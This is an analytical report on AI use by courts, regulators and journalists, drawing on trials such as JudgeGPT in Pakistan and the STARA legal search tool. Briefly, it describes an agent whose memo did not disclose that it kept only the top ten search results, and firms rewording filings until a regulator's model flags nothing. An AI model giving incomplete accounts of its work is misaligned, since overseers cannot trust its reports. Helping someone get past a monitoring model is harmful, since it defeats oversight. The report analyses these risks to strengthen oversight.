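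The fellowships' likely bias is easier to detect than bias from licensing deals. Donors who fear AI want more critical stories, and anyone can read those stories, check the facts and look up who paid. OpenAI did so with the NBC article and got a disclosure within weeks. If a newspaper never pursued a story because of a licensing deal, there would be no article to check or add a disclosure to.

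## What AI adds to the capacity of overseers

Overseers that gave up AI would keep their independence, but they would probably examine a shrinking share of what they should, because the organizations they oversee would go on using it. AI seems to have helped courts close more cases, and it has found laws that government lawyers had missed. There is much less evidence that it helps overseers make better decisions, or that they are catching up with companies that have the same tools and more money.

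### The price of going without

A regulator that reads one filing in a hundred will read only one in two hundred if companies use AI to double the number they file and the regulator reads no more than before. Shared errors, missed omissions and lost skills are real drawbacks of using AI, but an agency has to weigh them against the drawbacks of leaving most filings unread.

Courts face a similar problem. Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024 and has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Even independent judges are a weak check on a ministry if their court takes years to hear a complaint against it.

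AI could help overseers in three ways. It could increase their output, so that they finish more rulings, reviews or inspections. It could help them detect problems they would otherwise have missed. It could also improve their judgment about what the facts mean and how to respond. Evidence of one improvement is not evidence of the others, because a court can decide more cases by being careless, and an agency can detect more violations but respond badly to them. To deal with slow harm from AI, overseers mostly need detection and judgment.

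### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

The largest trial of AI in an oversight body measured output. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, report on 1,559 judges from 118 district courts, about half of Pakistan's trial judges. With the country's judicial academy, the researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. For each question it searches about 128,000 court opinions and 943 statutes, and gives the model the ten passages that match best. They assigned the judges at random to three groups:

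| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and training in how to use it | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| The general course only | 182 | – | – |

The extra use is relative to the third group, which had no access. Judges hardly used the tool without the targeted training, which consisted of six evening lectures over three weeks, with exercises in research, summarizing, drafting and checking citations.

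Pakistani courts record resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had received JudgeGPT and the targeted training in March 2024. In the median district that share was about a fifth, which corresponded to 1,848 more resolved cases a year, or 6.3% above the average of about 29,200.

That is a surprisingly large effect. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each of them must have resolved nearly a third more cases, or about 36 a month on top of the previous average of 115. Yet judges with the targeted training sent JudgeGPT only about five prompts a week. Either a single prompt saves a great deal of time, or something besides the chatbot contributed. Judges volunteered for the programme, so a district's share of trained judges depended partly on how many had signed up, and courts with many keen judges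 may have been speeding up anyway. The districts did look similar beforehand, and the result held when the researchers left out one region at a time, but they had court records for only one year after the first judges got access.

The court records also cannot show whether the training was necessary for the extra cases. Judges who got JudgeGPT with only the general course started in February 2025, after the records end. The trial shows that training increases use, but it is only a reasonable guess that access alone would have added few cases.

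### Whether the faster rulings were good ones

Judges can clear cases quickly by deciding them badly, so Mehmood and colleagues looked for signs of lower quality. About 19 in every 1,000 resolved cases led to an appeal within the district courts. This rate fell by less than 1% where exposure to JudgeGPT was higher, and the fall was not statistically significant under the strictest corrections. It is reassuring that appeals did not rise, but an appeal shows only that a litigant objected and could afford to continue, and a poor litigant may not appeal a bad ruling. Reversals by the High Courts would be a better measure, but they take years to appear.

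The researchers also collected about 4,000 opinions judges had submitted during the courses. Opinions from judges with JudgeGPT contained more text that the Pangram detector classed as AI-generated, and their length and readability were about the same as before. To measure legal quality, the researchers had another language model, GPT-5-mini, compare opinions each judge had written before and after the trial began. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the targeted training and 42% for those without JudgeGPT. This comparison covered only 259 judges, and the difference was borderline statistically significant.

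Two Pakistani lawyers, who did not know which opinions came first, checked a sample of these comparisons. They agreed with the model 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (73%). However, the model, GPT-5-mini, was grading text that judges had written partly with another OpenAI model. Goel and colleagues found favouritism among AI graders, so GPT-5-mini may simply rate AI prose more highly, and the lawyers' general agreement with it does not rule this out.

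However, opinions from judges with the targeted training cited about three fewer statutes and precedents than the control group's, which averaged about seven. The estimate is very imprecise, and the true difference could be zero. If real, the drop would matter more than smoother sentences, because an appeals court needs to see what law a judge relied on.

In the chat logs, judges used nearly 60% of their prompts to ask JudgeGPT for information, such as an explanation of a procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and asked it to write or edit the text. In another fifth, judges asked it to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order without much guidance. Colombia's Constitutional Court would leave this last group of tasks to the judge. Targeted training shifted use towards improving and summarizing text and away from open legal questions,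 where hallucinations are more likely.

None of these measures shows whether the right side won, so the trial is fairly good evidence that a court can produce more with AI but weak evidence that its judgment stayed as good.

### Finding laws that lawyers missed

Legal research offers better evidence on detection, because anyone can check the tool's results against the statute. Stanford University's RegLab built the Statutory Research Assistant, or STARA, to find every provision in a legal code that bears on a question. It splits the code into provisions while keeping track of the structure, then attaches to each one the definitions and cross-references needed to understand it. A language model then classifies each provision as relevant or not. An ordinary search would miss a provision whose meaning depends on a definition fifty pages earlier.

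Ho and Martin describe a test of STARA, an AI tool that searches statutes, based on a 2010 Supreme Court case about when the president may remove officials. Justice Stephen Breyer warned in dissent that the ruling could reach far beyond the accounting board at issue, and attached a 43-page appendix of federal offices whose heads were similarly protected from removal. His chambers presumably spent days searching the 60,000 pages of the US Code. In less than an hour, STARA recovered 93% of the offices on Breyer's list and found at least eight more that plausibly belonged on it. These included the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and the Supreme Court struck down its director's protection about a decade later.

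STARA also missed 7% of the offices on Breyer's list. The two searches missed different offices, so their combined list was more complete than either one. A regulator and a company that run the same model on the same files don't get this benefit, because they tend to miss the same things.

A larger test had a similar result. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months each year compiling the states' unemployment insurance laws. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) turned that compilation into 1,647 yes-or-no questions. STARA's answers matched the department's 83% of the time, compared with 64% for Lexis's survey tool and 58% for Westlaw's. When the researchers checked the statutes, they found that many of STARA's apparent errors were omissions by the department. For example, STARA found nine of the ten states that the department listed as helping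 unemployed people start businesses, plus five that the department had left out.

STARA's accuracy was 92% when Afane and colleagues corrected for such omissions. They made these corrections only for STARA, so 83% is still the fair figure to compare with the commercial tools. Some of them had helped build STARA, as had Ho, who directs RegLab. But readers can check their main finding against the published statutes, which contain the missing provisions.

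The Department of Justice once spent two years trying to count federal crimes and ended with a rough guess. RegLab's *What Is the Law?* reports that STARA, an AI tool, found 1,983 criminal provisions, seven times as many as the next-best tool in the comparison.

San Francisco's City Attorney has used the AI tool STARA to list the reports that city law requires. According to RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, legislation was then proposed to end or amend 36% of those requirements. People still had to judge which requirements were useless. That judgment matters for oversight because a tedious annual report may be the only place where a slow decline would show up.

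### What a good memo can hide

A general-purpose agent can attempt similar searches without special preparation. In Ho and Martin's 18-minute test on 88,800 public comments, Claude Fable 5 had to find out whether commenters had raised certain legal objections and whether the agency had answered them. It devised its own search strategy and went through more than 500,000 words of comments before writing its memo.

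AI can help a judge or reporter with no staff to spare find problems they would otherwise miss. For example, a court can strike down a rule because the agency left an objection unanswered, but only if somebody finds that objection among tens of thousands of public comments. Until recently that search took a team of lawyers, so a small charity would rarely have tried it.

But a reader of the memo could not have known that the agent kept only the top ten results of each search, apparently to save money. Ho and Martin give the example of an agent that searches for "law professors" but not for the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and so misses an objection that only the Sierra Club raised. The memo could miss objections this way even if every sentence in it were true, so it is good evidence that the agency failed to answer the objections it lists, but it does not reliably show that there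 were no others.

### Where to send the inspectors

Most regulators can inspect only a small share of the sites they oversee, so they could find more violations by choosing those sites better. In *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018) used past inspections to predict which American facilities would fail a water pollution inspection. They estimated that sending inspectors to the riskiest facilities could uncover more than seven times as many violations. When they kept a minimum chance of inspection for every facility and stayed within each state's budget, the estimate fell to about twice as many.

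An agency may do better to accept a smaller gain from AI and inspect some sites that its model rates as low-risk. These inspections let it discover violations that the model cannot predict, and stop companies from relaxing their compliance once they learn that their score is low.

Finding more violations does not always prevent more harm, since inspectors might just find more missing paperwork. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) measured injuries instead, in a study of US workplace safety inspections. The agency had chosen some workplaces at random, so the researchers could measure the effect of an inspection. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, and the researchers estimated that better targeting could have prevented about twice as many. Both studies estimate the gains from past data, and an agency that adopted such a system might gain less once companies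 adapted to it.

Financial regulators have gone further in using AI, but have less evidence that it helps. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, covers 130 central banks and other financial authorities. About 31% were piloting or using AI to watch markets and detect misconduct, 27% to supervise controls on money laundering and 25% to protect consumers. But 63% of the authorities said the value of AI was hard to measure.

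Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) receives a billion rows of data a day. Its chief executive said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026) that the FCA was "exploring" AI agents as a "first responder" to help it tackle market abuse faster. PYMNTS reports that the FCA also plans to use generative AI to speed up authorizations and sort the information that firms send in. In December, *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) described agencies that use AI to monitor financial exposures and communications.

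The FCA already has to rely on some kind of software, rather than careful human review of everything, because no person could read a billion rows a day. Faster alerts alone would increase its output, but to show that AI agents detect more abuse, it would need to count the cases they found that its existing alerts had missed, and the cases that only the existing alerts caught.

### Investigations that needed a machine

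Journalists have used machine learning to find stories they could not have found by reading alone. For a 2016 series on doctors and sexual abuse, the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* collected more than 100,000 disciplinary documents from medical regulators across the United States. A program estimated how likely each one was to concern sexual misconduct, and reporters read the likely ones. They identified more than 2,400 doctors whom regulators had disciplined for sexual misconduct involving patients, about half of whom still had licences. The documents were already public, but nobody had compiled them to see how often regulators were lenient.

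In 2017 BuzzFeed News trained a program on the flight paths of nearly 100 FBI and Department of Homeland Security planes. The program then searched the flight records of about 20,000 aircraft for similar patterns and found surveillance planes that the public had not known about. Reporters checked the candidates against registration records and other evidence. Some turned out to be skydiving planes, which fly in small circles as surveillance planes do.

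The *New York Times* used an AI tool in 2023 to search satellite images of southern Gaza for bomb craters. Reporters reviewed the results by hand and kept craters about 40 feet across or wider, a size that munitions experts said usually meant a 2,000-pound bomb. They identified 208 in an area where Israel had told civilians to go for safety.

In all three investigations, the program only suggested where to look, and reporters confirmed each finding with evidence from other sources. This guards against false accusations but does little to catch missed cases, because nobody checks the documents or images that the program ranks low. All three newsrooms could accept missed cases, since 2,400 doctors would be a scandal even if the true number were 3,000. Missed cases would be a bigger problem for a reporter who wanted to show that a practice was rare or had stopped.

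Each of these programs also looked for only one thing, which a person had first decided was worth looking for. The *Journal-Constitution*'s reporters, for example, already suspected that regulators were forgiving abusive doctors. A newsroom that waited for a tool to suggest the subject might never have started the investigation.

### Better questions

AI models already do well on some tests of legal judgment. In a study that Ho and Martin cite, contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of fellow professors in roughly 75% of comparisons. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-5 followed the law more consistently than federal judges did. In both studies someone else had chosen the questions, whereas overseers also have to decide which questions to ask.

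Ho and Martin had a model read the briefs in an appeal and write questions for the judges to ask. The questions were plausible enough that an audience at a judicial conference could not agree which of two questions a human had asked. But each issue's share of the questions roughly matched its share of the briefs. This is a limitation because judges often use a hearing to press the parties on what they have left out.

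Powerful companies choose what goes into their own filings, so an examiner who prepares for a meeting with questions a model drew from those filings may end up discussing whatever the company wanted to discuss. Instructing the model to look for gaps might help, although models have been poor at noticing omissions in medical notes. In another of Ho and Martin's tests, a model given a question containing an invented legal holding treated the holding as real and based its argument on it.

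### Caputo and Broughel on scrutable government

Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argues that AI could make agencies both more capable and "scrutable", so that outsiders can follow how they reach decisions. Caputo sees a bureaucracy as society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding and remembering on a large scale, and thinks AI could improve all four.

The economist James Broughel (2026) disagrees, arguing in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that Caputo describes what agencies can do but leaves out what they want to do. An agency's published reasons may not be its real ones. If officials choose a rule first and justify it afterwards, AI will only polish the justification. The public would get more documents without learning more about the decision.

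Broughel adds that AI may damage the information agencies receive. A detailed comment on a proposed rule used to take money and expertise to write, so its quality suggested the sender had something at stake and knew the subject. Once anyone can produce such comments for almost nothing, officials may discount them all, and people with real knowledge will have less reason to write. Fake comments were a problem before generative AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 decision about internet regulation were fabricated.

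In a short reply published with Broughel's essay, Caputo suggests that Congress, courts and the public could use advanced AI to examine agencies' decisions directly, which might give agencies a reason to behave better. Caputo accepts that more capability may not bring more accountability and that legal reform is probably necessary.

The comment search supports one part of Caputo's reply, the claim that AI can expose bad reasons. An outsider with an AI agent can now check whether an agency answered the objections it received, and an agency that expects this check has a reason to answer them. The same outsider could look for contradictions between the reasons an agency gave for different rules. Neither check would reveal a motive that the agency left out of its stated reasons, so Broughel seems right that AI cannot expose insincere ones. Employees, emails and witnesses might reveal such a motive,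 but reaching them still takes a reporter with good contacts or a court that orders disclosure.

### Whether overseers are catching up

An overseer can become much more capable with AI and still fall behind. Suppose companies file 10,000 pages a year and an agency reads 1,000 of them. With AI the agency reads 5,000, but the companies use AI too and now file 100,000. The agency reads five times as much, but its share falls from 10% to 5%. Without AI its share would have fallen to 1%, so the agency is right to use it.

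Something like this may be happening in finance. The Cambridge survey found that 40% of financial firms were at an advanced stage of AI adoption, compared with 20% of regulators. Nearly half of the regulators were only exploring AI or not using it at all, and almost as many said a lack of training, talent or technology held them back. Adoption is a crude measure, since a bank may use AI mainly to answer customers' emails, which gives it no advantage over its supervisor. The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* reports that only 24% of authorities collect data on how the industry uses AI and 43% have no plans to start within two years, so most supervisors could not say how far behind they are.

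Companies that develop AI have a further advantage, because they can use a new model before they release it. After the release, a public agency still has to buy the model, approve its security and train staff.

Companies can also use a regulator's AI tools to weaken its oversight. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 76% of firms and 48% of regulators use OpenAI's models. A firm that knew or guessed which model its regulator used could test a draft filing on that model and reword it until the model flagged no problems. Well-resourced companies have long been able to flood an agency with technical material, and AI makes this cheaper.

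AI helps overseers most when the other side cannot overwhelm them with more material to examine. Companies can file more pages, but they cannot add craters to a satellite image or provisions to the US Code, and a factory cannot distract an inspector by discharging more waste. AI that can read every document also makes it harder for a company to hide a practice, because the company has to keep it out of all of them, while overseers need only one good piece of evidence.

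However, AI cannot analyze information that overseers have not obtained. Supervisors generally lack the detailed, real-time data that firms have about their own operations, and S&P Global calls data problems the main obstacle to supervisors' adoption of AI. A bank's software can follow each transaction as it happens, while the supervisor's may have to work from a quarterly return. If human review of a bank's automated decisions is declining and the return does not cover it, a better model will not detect the decline. The supervisor would first have to think of asking about it and then require the bank to answer.

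## Ways to keep oversight bodies independent while they use AI

An overseer can use AI and still judge independently, but hardly anyone has tested the arrangements meant to make this possible. In the most promising one, staff handle a random sample of cases without AI, and the agency compares their findings with the tool's. Adding a second vendor helps less than one might expect. Courts could run their own access to AI models quite cheaply. Proposals to make newsrooms less dependent on AI companies' money tend to make them dependent on something else.

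| Failure | Proposals | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | A random sample handled without AI, a second vendor, open models | Staff time | One court trial and laboratory tests of models |
| Vendor control | A court-run sandbox, a court's own model, contract terms, a conflict rule | Engineers and legal work | Stanford's sandbox and South Korea's pilot |
| Lost skill | Regular work without tools, protected specialist posts | Slower work and salaries | Studies of airline pilots |
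| Hidden use | Disclosure in rules, judgments and news stories | Readers' trust | Experiments with readers |
| AI companies' money | Collective licensing, bargaining laws, disclosure of deals, public or endowed funding | Separate deals, or public money | Denmark, Australia and Canada |
| All of these | A ban | The capacity that AI adds | Several known breaches |

### Checking a random sample without AI

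To learn what a screening tool misses, an agency has to read some of what the tool set aside. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 complaints a year. Its tool flags 1,000 of them, and staff who read those find 240 serious ones. Nobody reads the other 9,000. The agency now draws 600 of these at random, and examiners read them in full without help from the tool. They find four serious complaints, so the estimated number among all 9,000 is:

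9,000 × 4/600 = 60

The tool therefore caught about 240 of 300 serious complaints, or 80%. At ten minutes each, the check takes 100 hours of staff time.

Four missed complaints are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 missed complaints to about 150, so the tool may have caught between about 60% and 94% of the serious complaints. A sample four times as large would take 400 hours of work and, if examiners found missed complaints at the same rate, would narrow the range to roughly 35 to 95. Even if the examiners had found none in the sample of 600, the tool could still have missed up to about 45.

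The four complaints may be more useful than the estimate, because staff can look for what they have in common. If all four describe patients who gradually stopped seeing a doctor, the agency has found a type of complaint that the tool misses. Repeating the sample every year would also let the agency detect a slow rise in complaints that the tool never flags.

Checking a selection tool by sampling is an established practice. Lawyers who use software to find relevant documents for a lawsuit commonly sample the documents it rejected to estimate how many relevant ones it missed. The US Internal Revenue Service audits some tax returns at random, partly to improve the formula that selects returns for ordinary audits. No regulator appears to have published a similar check on a language model.

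A sample of discarded files shows what a tool misses but not how it changes decisions. To measure that, an overseer has to choose at random which cases to handle with the tool and which without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use this design to compare a person alone, a person with AI and AI alone. The paper applies it to the randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw risk scores in only some cases. The scores did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with either the score or a language model would have made them worse. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, calls the Dane County trial the first randomized field trial of how AI risk scores affect judges' decisions, so courts have adopted such scores with very little evidence of this kind.

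That trial could check decisions against an outcome, which was whether a released defendant returned to court. Many regulatory decisions have no such outcome, or take years to show one. Experts can instead settle the right answers in advance, as they did for *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A court may issue a default judgment when a defendant never responds, but only if the plaintiff has met certain requirements. The study randomly assigned people to check these requirements with or without an AI assistant, kept the two groups in separate rooms and allowed ten minutes per case. Each group completed 204 evaluations at 12 per person, which implies 17 people per group. Each participant received a $100 gift card and dinner, so the participants cost little more than $3,400 in total, though preparing the correct answers presumably cost much more.

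An agency with a backlog would be tempted to cancel the sample first, because it produces no finished cases the public would notice. Examiners who know they are part of a comparison may also work harder than usual, which would make the unaided method look better than it is. The most serious weakness is that examiners can find only what they can recognize. If they have lost the skill, or miss the same things as the tool, the sample will make it look as if the tool misses nothing.

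### Why a second vendor helps less than it seems to

Buying from two AI companies protects an agency if one of them withdraws its product. It protects less well against error, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining different models made joint failures in software less common, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent. If the same held for an agency whose first tool missed 60 complaints, a second tool that would have caught 48 of them with independent errors would catch fewer than 24.

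Using a different company's model to check an AI's work may not help. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that Google's Gemma and the larger of two Qwen models, which come from Alibaba, made more similar errors than the two Qwen models did, contrary to the expectation that a checker from another model family would make different mistakes. The set-up whose errors least resembled those of the model it replaced improved the results by 10.0 percentage points, while the one whose errors most resembled them improved the results by 3.0. This suggests, though only tentatively because the study compared just six set-ups, that the benefit depends on how differently the models err.

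An agency should therefore test a second model on its own cases before paying for it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that differences in company name and design are weak evidence that models are independent, and that an audit has to measure how the models behave and check those measurements against real failures. Complaints that the first tool missed would be ideal test cases, and the random sample supplies a few more each year. The agency would have to repeat the test whenever either company updated its model.

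Open models, which anyone can download and run, protect an agency better against a vendor's control than against shared errors. The agency can keep one version for years on its own computers, where the developer can't change it or see the questions. But developers train open models on much of the same public text as commercial ones, so the errors of the two probably overlap. Ho and Martin add that a court with its own computers would have to use smaller models than the best commercial ones, though the gap seems to be closing.

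### A sandbox that the courts run

Ho and Martin want the US judiciary to run a "sandbox", a secure website where judges and their staff can try several companies' models. The courts would control the website, the logins and the records of each test, while the models would stay on the companies' computers. A judge could put one research question to several models, inspect the sources and steps behind each answer, and compare the results with ordinary research. Courts would start with public documents only. They would record which version of a model gave each answer, because the result may be impossible to reproduce after an update.

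Stanford University has something similar for its nearly 40,000 students, faculty and staff. It lightly modified the free program LibreChat, and at first had no dedicated AI team. The system now takes one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors. The models cost tens of thousands of dollars a month, or very roughly a dollar per person a month. Having AI agents search whole dockets for judges would cost more, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

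Much of the protection would come from the courts' contracts with AI companies. Ho and Martin want terms that bar the companies from keeping the courts' data or training on it, restrict their employees' access to prompts, forbid profiling of users, and require notice of important changes to a model. Other terms would limit a company's ability to give judges a different product from everyone else's. Ho and Martin recommend that the whole judiciary negotiate together, but concede that even then it might spend less than a mid-sized company with engineers.

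A court cannot easily tell whether a vendor is keeping these promises. It could test the promise of equal treatment by buying ordinary accounts under private names and asking the same questions through them. It has no similar way to check that a vendor has deleted a prompt, so it would need a right to inspect the vendor's systems or an auditor whom the vendor does not pay. Courts that use the sandbox also still depend on the vendors for the models. A judge could compare answers from four models and still miss an error that all four made.

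### South Korea's court model

In January 2025 an advisory committee to the head of South Korea's Supreme Court recommended that the courts develop their own AI models, mainly to protect trial data, according to MLex's *Let's build own AI models for courts, South Korea panel advises* (2025). A pilot system that opened in February 2026 searches precedents, statutes and manuals, summarizes the results and shows the sources. Choi (2026), in *"AI to Assist Judges"... Court Pilots AI Trial Support System*, reports that the system runs inside the courts' own network and uses no commercial language models.

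The courts, however, built the platform with a contractor, which the Asia Business Daily's *KT Embarks on 14.5 Billion KRW "Supreme Court AI Platform" Project* identifies as a group of companies led by KT, a large telecoms company. KT planned to base the system on its own language model and hoped the project would help it win other customers. The arrangement keeps case files away from American AI companies, but the courts still have a vendor, and KT may appear before them as a party. It is still an improvement if the cases that worry people most involve the developers of the leading models.

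Estimates of the cost may differ only because they include different things. Ho and Martin put it at more than $7 million. Lee (2026), in *AI ‘ghost cases’ haunt South Korean courtrooms*, reports that the courts have secured 16.1 billion won ($10.6 million). At the exchange rate implied by Lee's figures, KT's four-year contract of 14.5 billion won is worth about $9.5 million.

Progress has been slow. The courts budgeted 10.8 billion won in 2026 for this system and another to support sentencing, but by September they had spent only money left over from 2025. A Korean report by Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), *법원 AI 예산 108억원 편성하고도 집행 0원*, takes these figures from Kim Dong-ah, a member of parliament, who also objects that the project will process more than 7.2 million case records without its own privacy assessment.

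The pilot has not replaced commercial tools either. In March 2026 the courts began distributing a guide to using products such as ChatGPT and Gemini safely, which The Asia Business Daily's *AI Guidebook for Judges on Safe Use in Trials Released* attributes to judges' growing need for them. Outsiders also know little about how well Korean legal models work. *Governing adjudication with AI* (Oh, 2026) reviewed the country's research on predicting judgments and found no legal study that evaluated a domestic model, and no study co-written by an engineer and a legal scholar. A court that builds its own tool also has a reason to judge it favorably, so South Korea's courts need outside testing as much as a court that buys from OpenAI does.

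### Keeping a vendor's tool out of its own cases

A simpler rule would forbid overseers from using a company's AI in any matter that concerns that company. No court or agency appears to have adopted such a rule, but similar ones exist for financial conflicts. A US federal judge who owns even one share in a party to a case must step aside. Courts already check for such conflicts when they assign cases, and could also check which companies' AI tools the judge uses.

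A rule against using a company's AI model to oversee that company would be easy to follow while several companies sell good models. It would remove the small favouritism that some models show towards their makers and keep a judge's questions about a company from reaching that company. But an overseer would have to know which model each of its products uses, and vendors do not always disclose this. It would also have to decide how far a conflict of interest extends. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so a strict rule could exclude several suppliers from one case.

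Some cases concern the whole industry. If a court decides whether AI companies may train on copyrighted books, every major developer has a stake in the answer, so switching from Claude to Gemini would not remove the conflict of interest. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation could run into the same problem. For these cases, the overseer needs either an open model on its own computers or people who can do the work without AI.

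### Practising without the tools

Airlines have faced this problem for decades because autopilots do most of the flying. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, after flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors.

A study published the next year suggests that such practice should include the mental parts of a job. Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still fly by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next or noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

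If oversight is similar, an examiner who occasionally writes a report without AI may be practising the wrong thing. The examiner also needs to open a new file with no summary, decide what matters in it and work out what is missing. The random sample provides this practice, so one set of unaided cases can both test the tool and maintain the staff's skills. If examiners work without AI on one day in twenty and get half as much done on those days, the agency loses 2.5% of its output, though nobody knows whether one day in twenty is enough.

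New employees probably need more practice without AI, because they have no earlier skills to maintain. An agency could have them handle cases by hand for a full year before they get the tool, but a short-staffed office would find this hard to justify, and applicants used to working with AI might not accept it.

Lee Ho-sun, a law professor at Kookmin University in Seoul, warns in The Korea Times' *AI expected to streamline dockets, reduce backlogs in Korean courts* that judges may check the output of the courts' new AI system at first, then stop as they come to depend on it. A protected specialist post would make at least one person responsible for keeping those checks going. The oversight body would guarantee the specialist's salary for several years and promise not to replace the specialist with software, much as a newspaper might do for a reporter on the AI beat. No study seems to have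 measured whether such posts work.

A specialist may also leave for a company that pays several times as much, or grow too close to the people they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant but moves them after at most seven years. This helps keep inspectors from growing too close to plant staff, but the agency loses some of what each inspector has learned about the plant.

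### Making AI use visible

Outsiders cannot check how AI affected a decision unless they know it was used, and the US federal inventory of AI uses does not list which rules agencies drafted with AI. A post on Notice & Comment, the administrative law blog, argues that the law may already entitle the public to more information. Courts have long read the Administrative Procedure Act as requiring agencies to reveal the "critical factual material" behind a proposed rule, including the data and assumptions. On this view, an agency that relied on an AI summary of the evidence might have to publish the summary.

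The need could grow quickly. In 2025 the US DOGE Service, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations and claimed that AI would save 93% of the working hours, according to another post on the blog. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, has suggested only that agencies "might prioritize transparency" about AI, in a passage quoted by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group.

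A useful disclosure would identify which model an agency or judge used, at which step, and who checked the result. "AI assisted with this document" could mean a spelling check or the whole analysis. Keeping this record would take little effort if the software did it automatically. The greater problem is that a disclosure gives opponents something to attack, so officials may prefer to say nothing or to attach a vague sentence to everything. Lee reports that South Korea's courts want to make parties disclose AI use in their filings. Litigants might reasonably ask judges to disclose their own use.

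Disclosing AI use usually lowers trust. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, describes 13 experiments at the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants, in which people consistently trusted others less after learning that they had used AI. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use, but that encourages honesty only if exposure is likely. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, a person who cares only about trust will still keep quiet when the chance of exposure is below one half. The researchers do not know whether the effect will fade as AI becomes more common, according to a University of Arizona article.

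In news, the amount of detail in an AI disclosure seems to affect readers' trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people read short articles from an invented news outlet, all produced with help from AI. Some articles had no disclosure, some had a single line, and some had a paragraph with a description of what the AI had done, a statement that a person had reviewed the article, and an address for reporting errors. The single line did not lower readers' trust or their willingness to subscribe, but the paragraph lowered both. Even so, about two thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed version.

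Participants could also spend a token to see the article's original source. They did so least often when there was no disclosure and most often when it was detailed. This is good for oversight, even if it is bad for business, because it means that disclosure makes readers check. Readers who trust AI-generated articles less may also be right to do so, since Russell and colleagues found false or unsupported claims far more often in articles that a detector had labelled AI-generated.

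A newspaper that loses subscribers by explaining how it uses AI will be tempted to explain less. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) reports some compromises that readers suggested, such as a short label that expands to show details, a chart of how much of the article came from AI, and a "no AI" label. Nobody has yet shown that these keep disclosure from reducing trust.

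A newspaper's AI policy does not guarantee that it will disclose AI use. Russell and colleagues examined one flagged article from each of 200 newspapers. Twelve of the newspapers had a public policy that allowed AI, but only seven of the 200 articles disclosed AI use, so at least five of the 12 published a flagged article without a disclosure. Russell and colleagues suggest that reporters log their AI use as they work, and that guest writers declare theirs when they submit an article. But a reporter's log would miss AI-generated text that the reporter unknowingly received from someone else. For example, one article seemed to be written by a person but contained a quotation, probably supplied by the source, that the detector marked as AI-generated.

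### Changing where the money comes from

When publishers license their work together, an AI company can no longer reward or punish a single newspaper. A Reuters Institute article describes several attempts to do this. The RSL Collective would sell AI companies one licence to all its members' work and share out the income. It has about 1,500 members, including the *Guardian*, the Associated Press and Reddit, but the licence was not yet active when the article appeared. SPUR, whose founders include the BBC, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian*, develops common standards but leaves its members free to make their own deals.

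Denmark has the most experience with collective negotiation. Almost its entire news industry, including the public broadcaster, has negotiated through one organization, DPCMO, since 2021. DPCMO has interim agreements with Google, Bing and other search engines, although it still disagrees with Google about the price. It has no deal with most large AI companies, and no Danish news organization has signed separately with OpenAI. In February 2026, DPCMO announced lawsuits against OpenAI and LinkedIn.

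Collective bargaining has so far left Danish newspapers without any money from OpenAI, which is the main reason they do not depend on its payments. It has also given nearly all of them an interest in the same lawsuit, so few Danish outlets can report on OpenAI with nothing at stake. If the AI companies agree to pay, every newspaper will have the same reason to fear the end of the contract. Collective licensing removes an AI company's power over a single editor, but it could give the company more influence over a whole country's press.

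Bargaining laws make technology companies negotiate with news publishers. Australia's 2021 law threatened large platforms with compulsory arbitration. Google and Facebook signed deals with publishers to avoid it, but in 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would not renew its deals. When Canada passed a similar law in 2023, Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, while Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there. Both laws were aimed at search engines and social networks. An AI company covered by such a law could respond as Meta did in Canada and leave the country's newspapers out of its answers. These laws also require someone to decide which outlets count as news organizations, and a government could use that decision against its critics.

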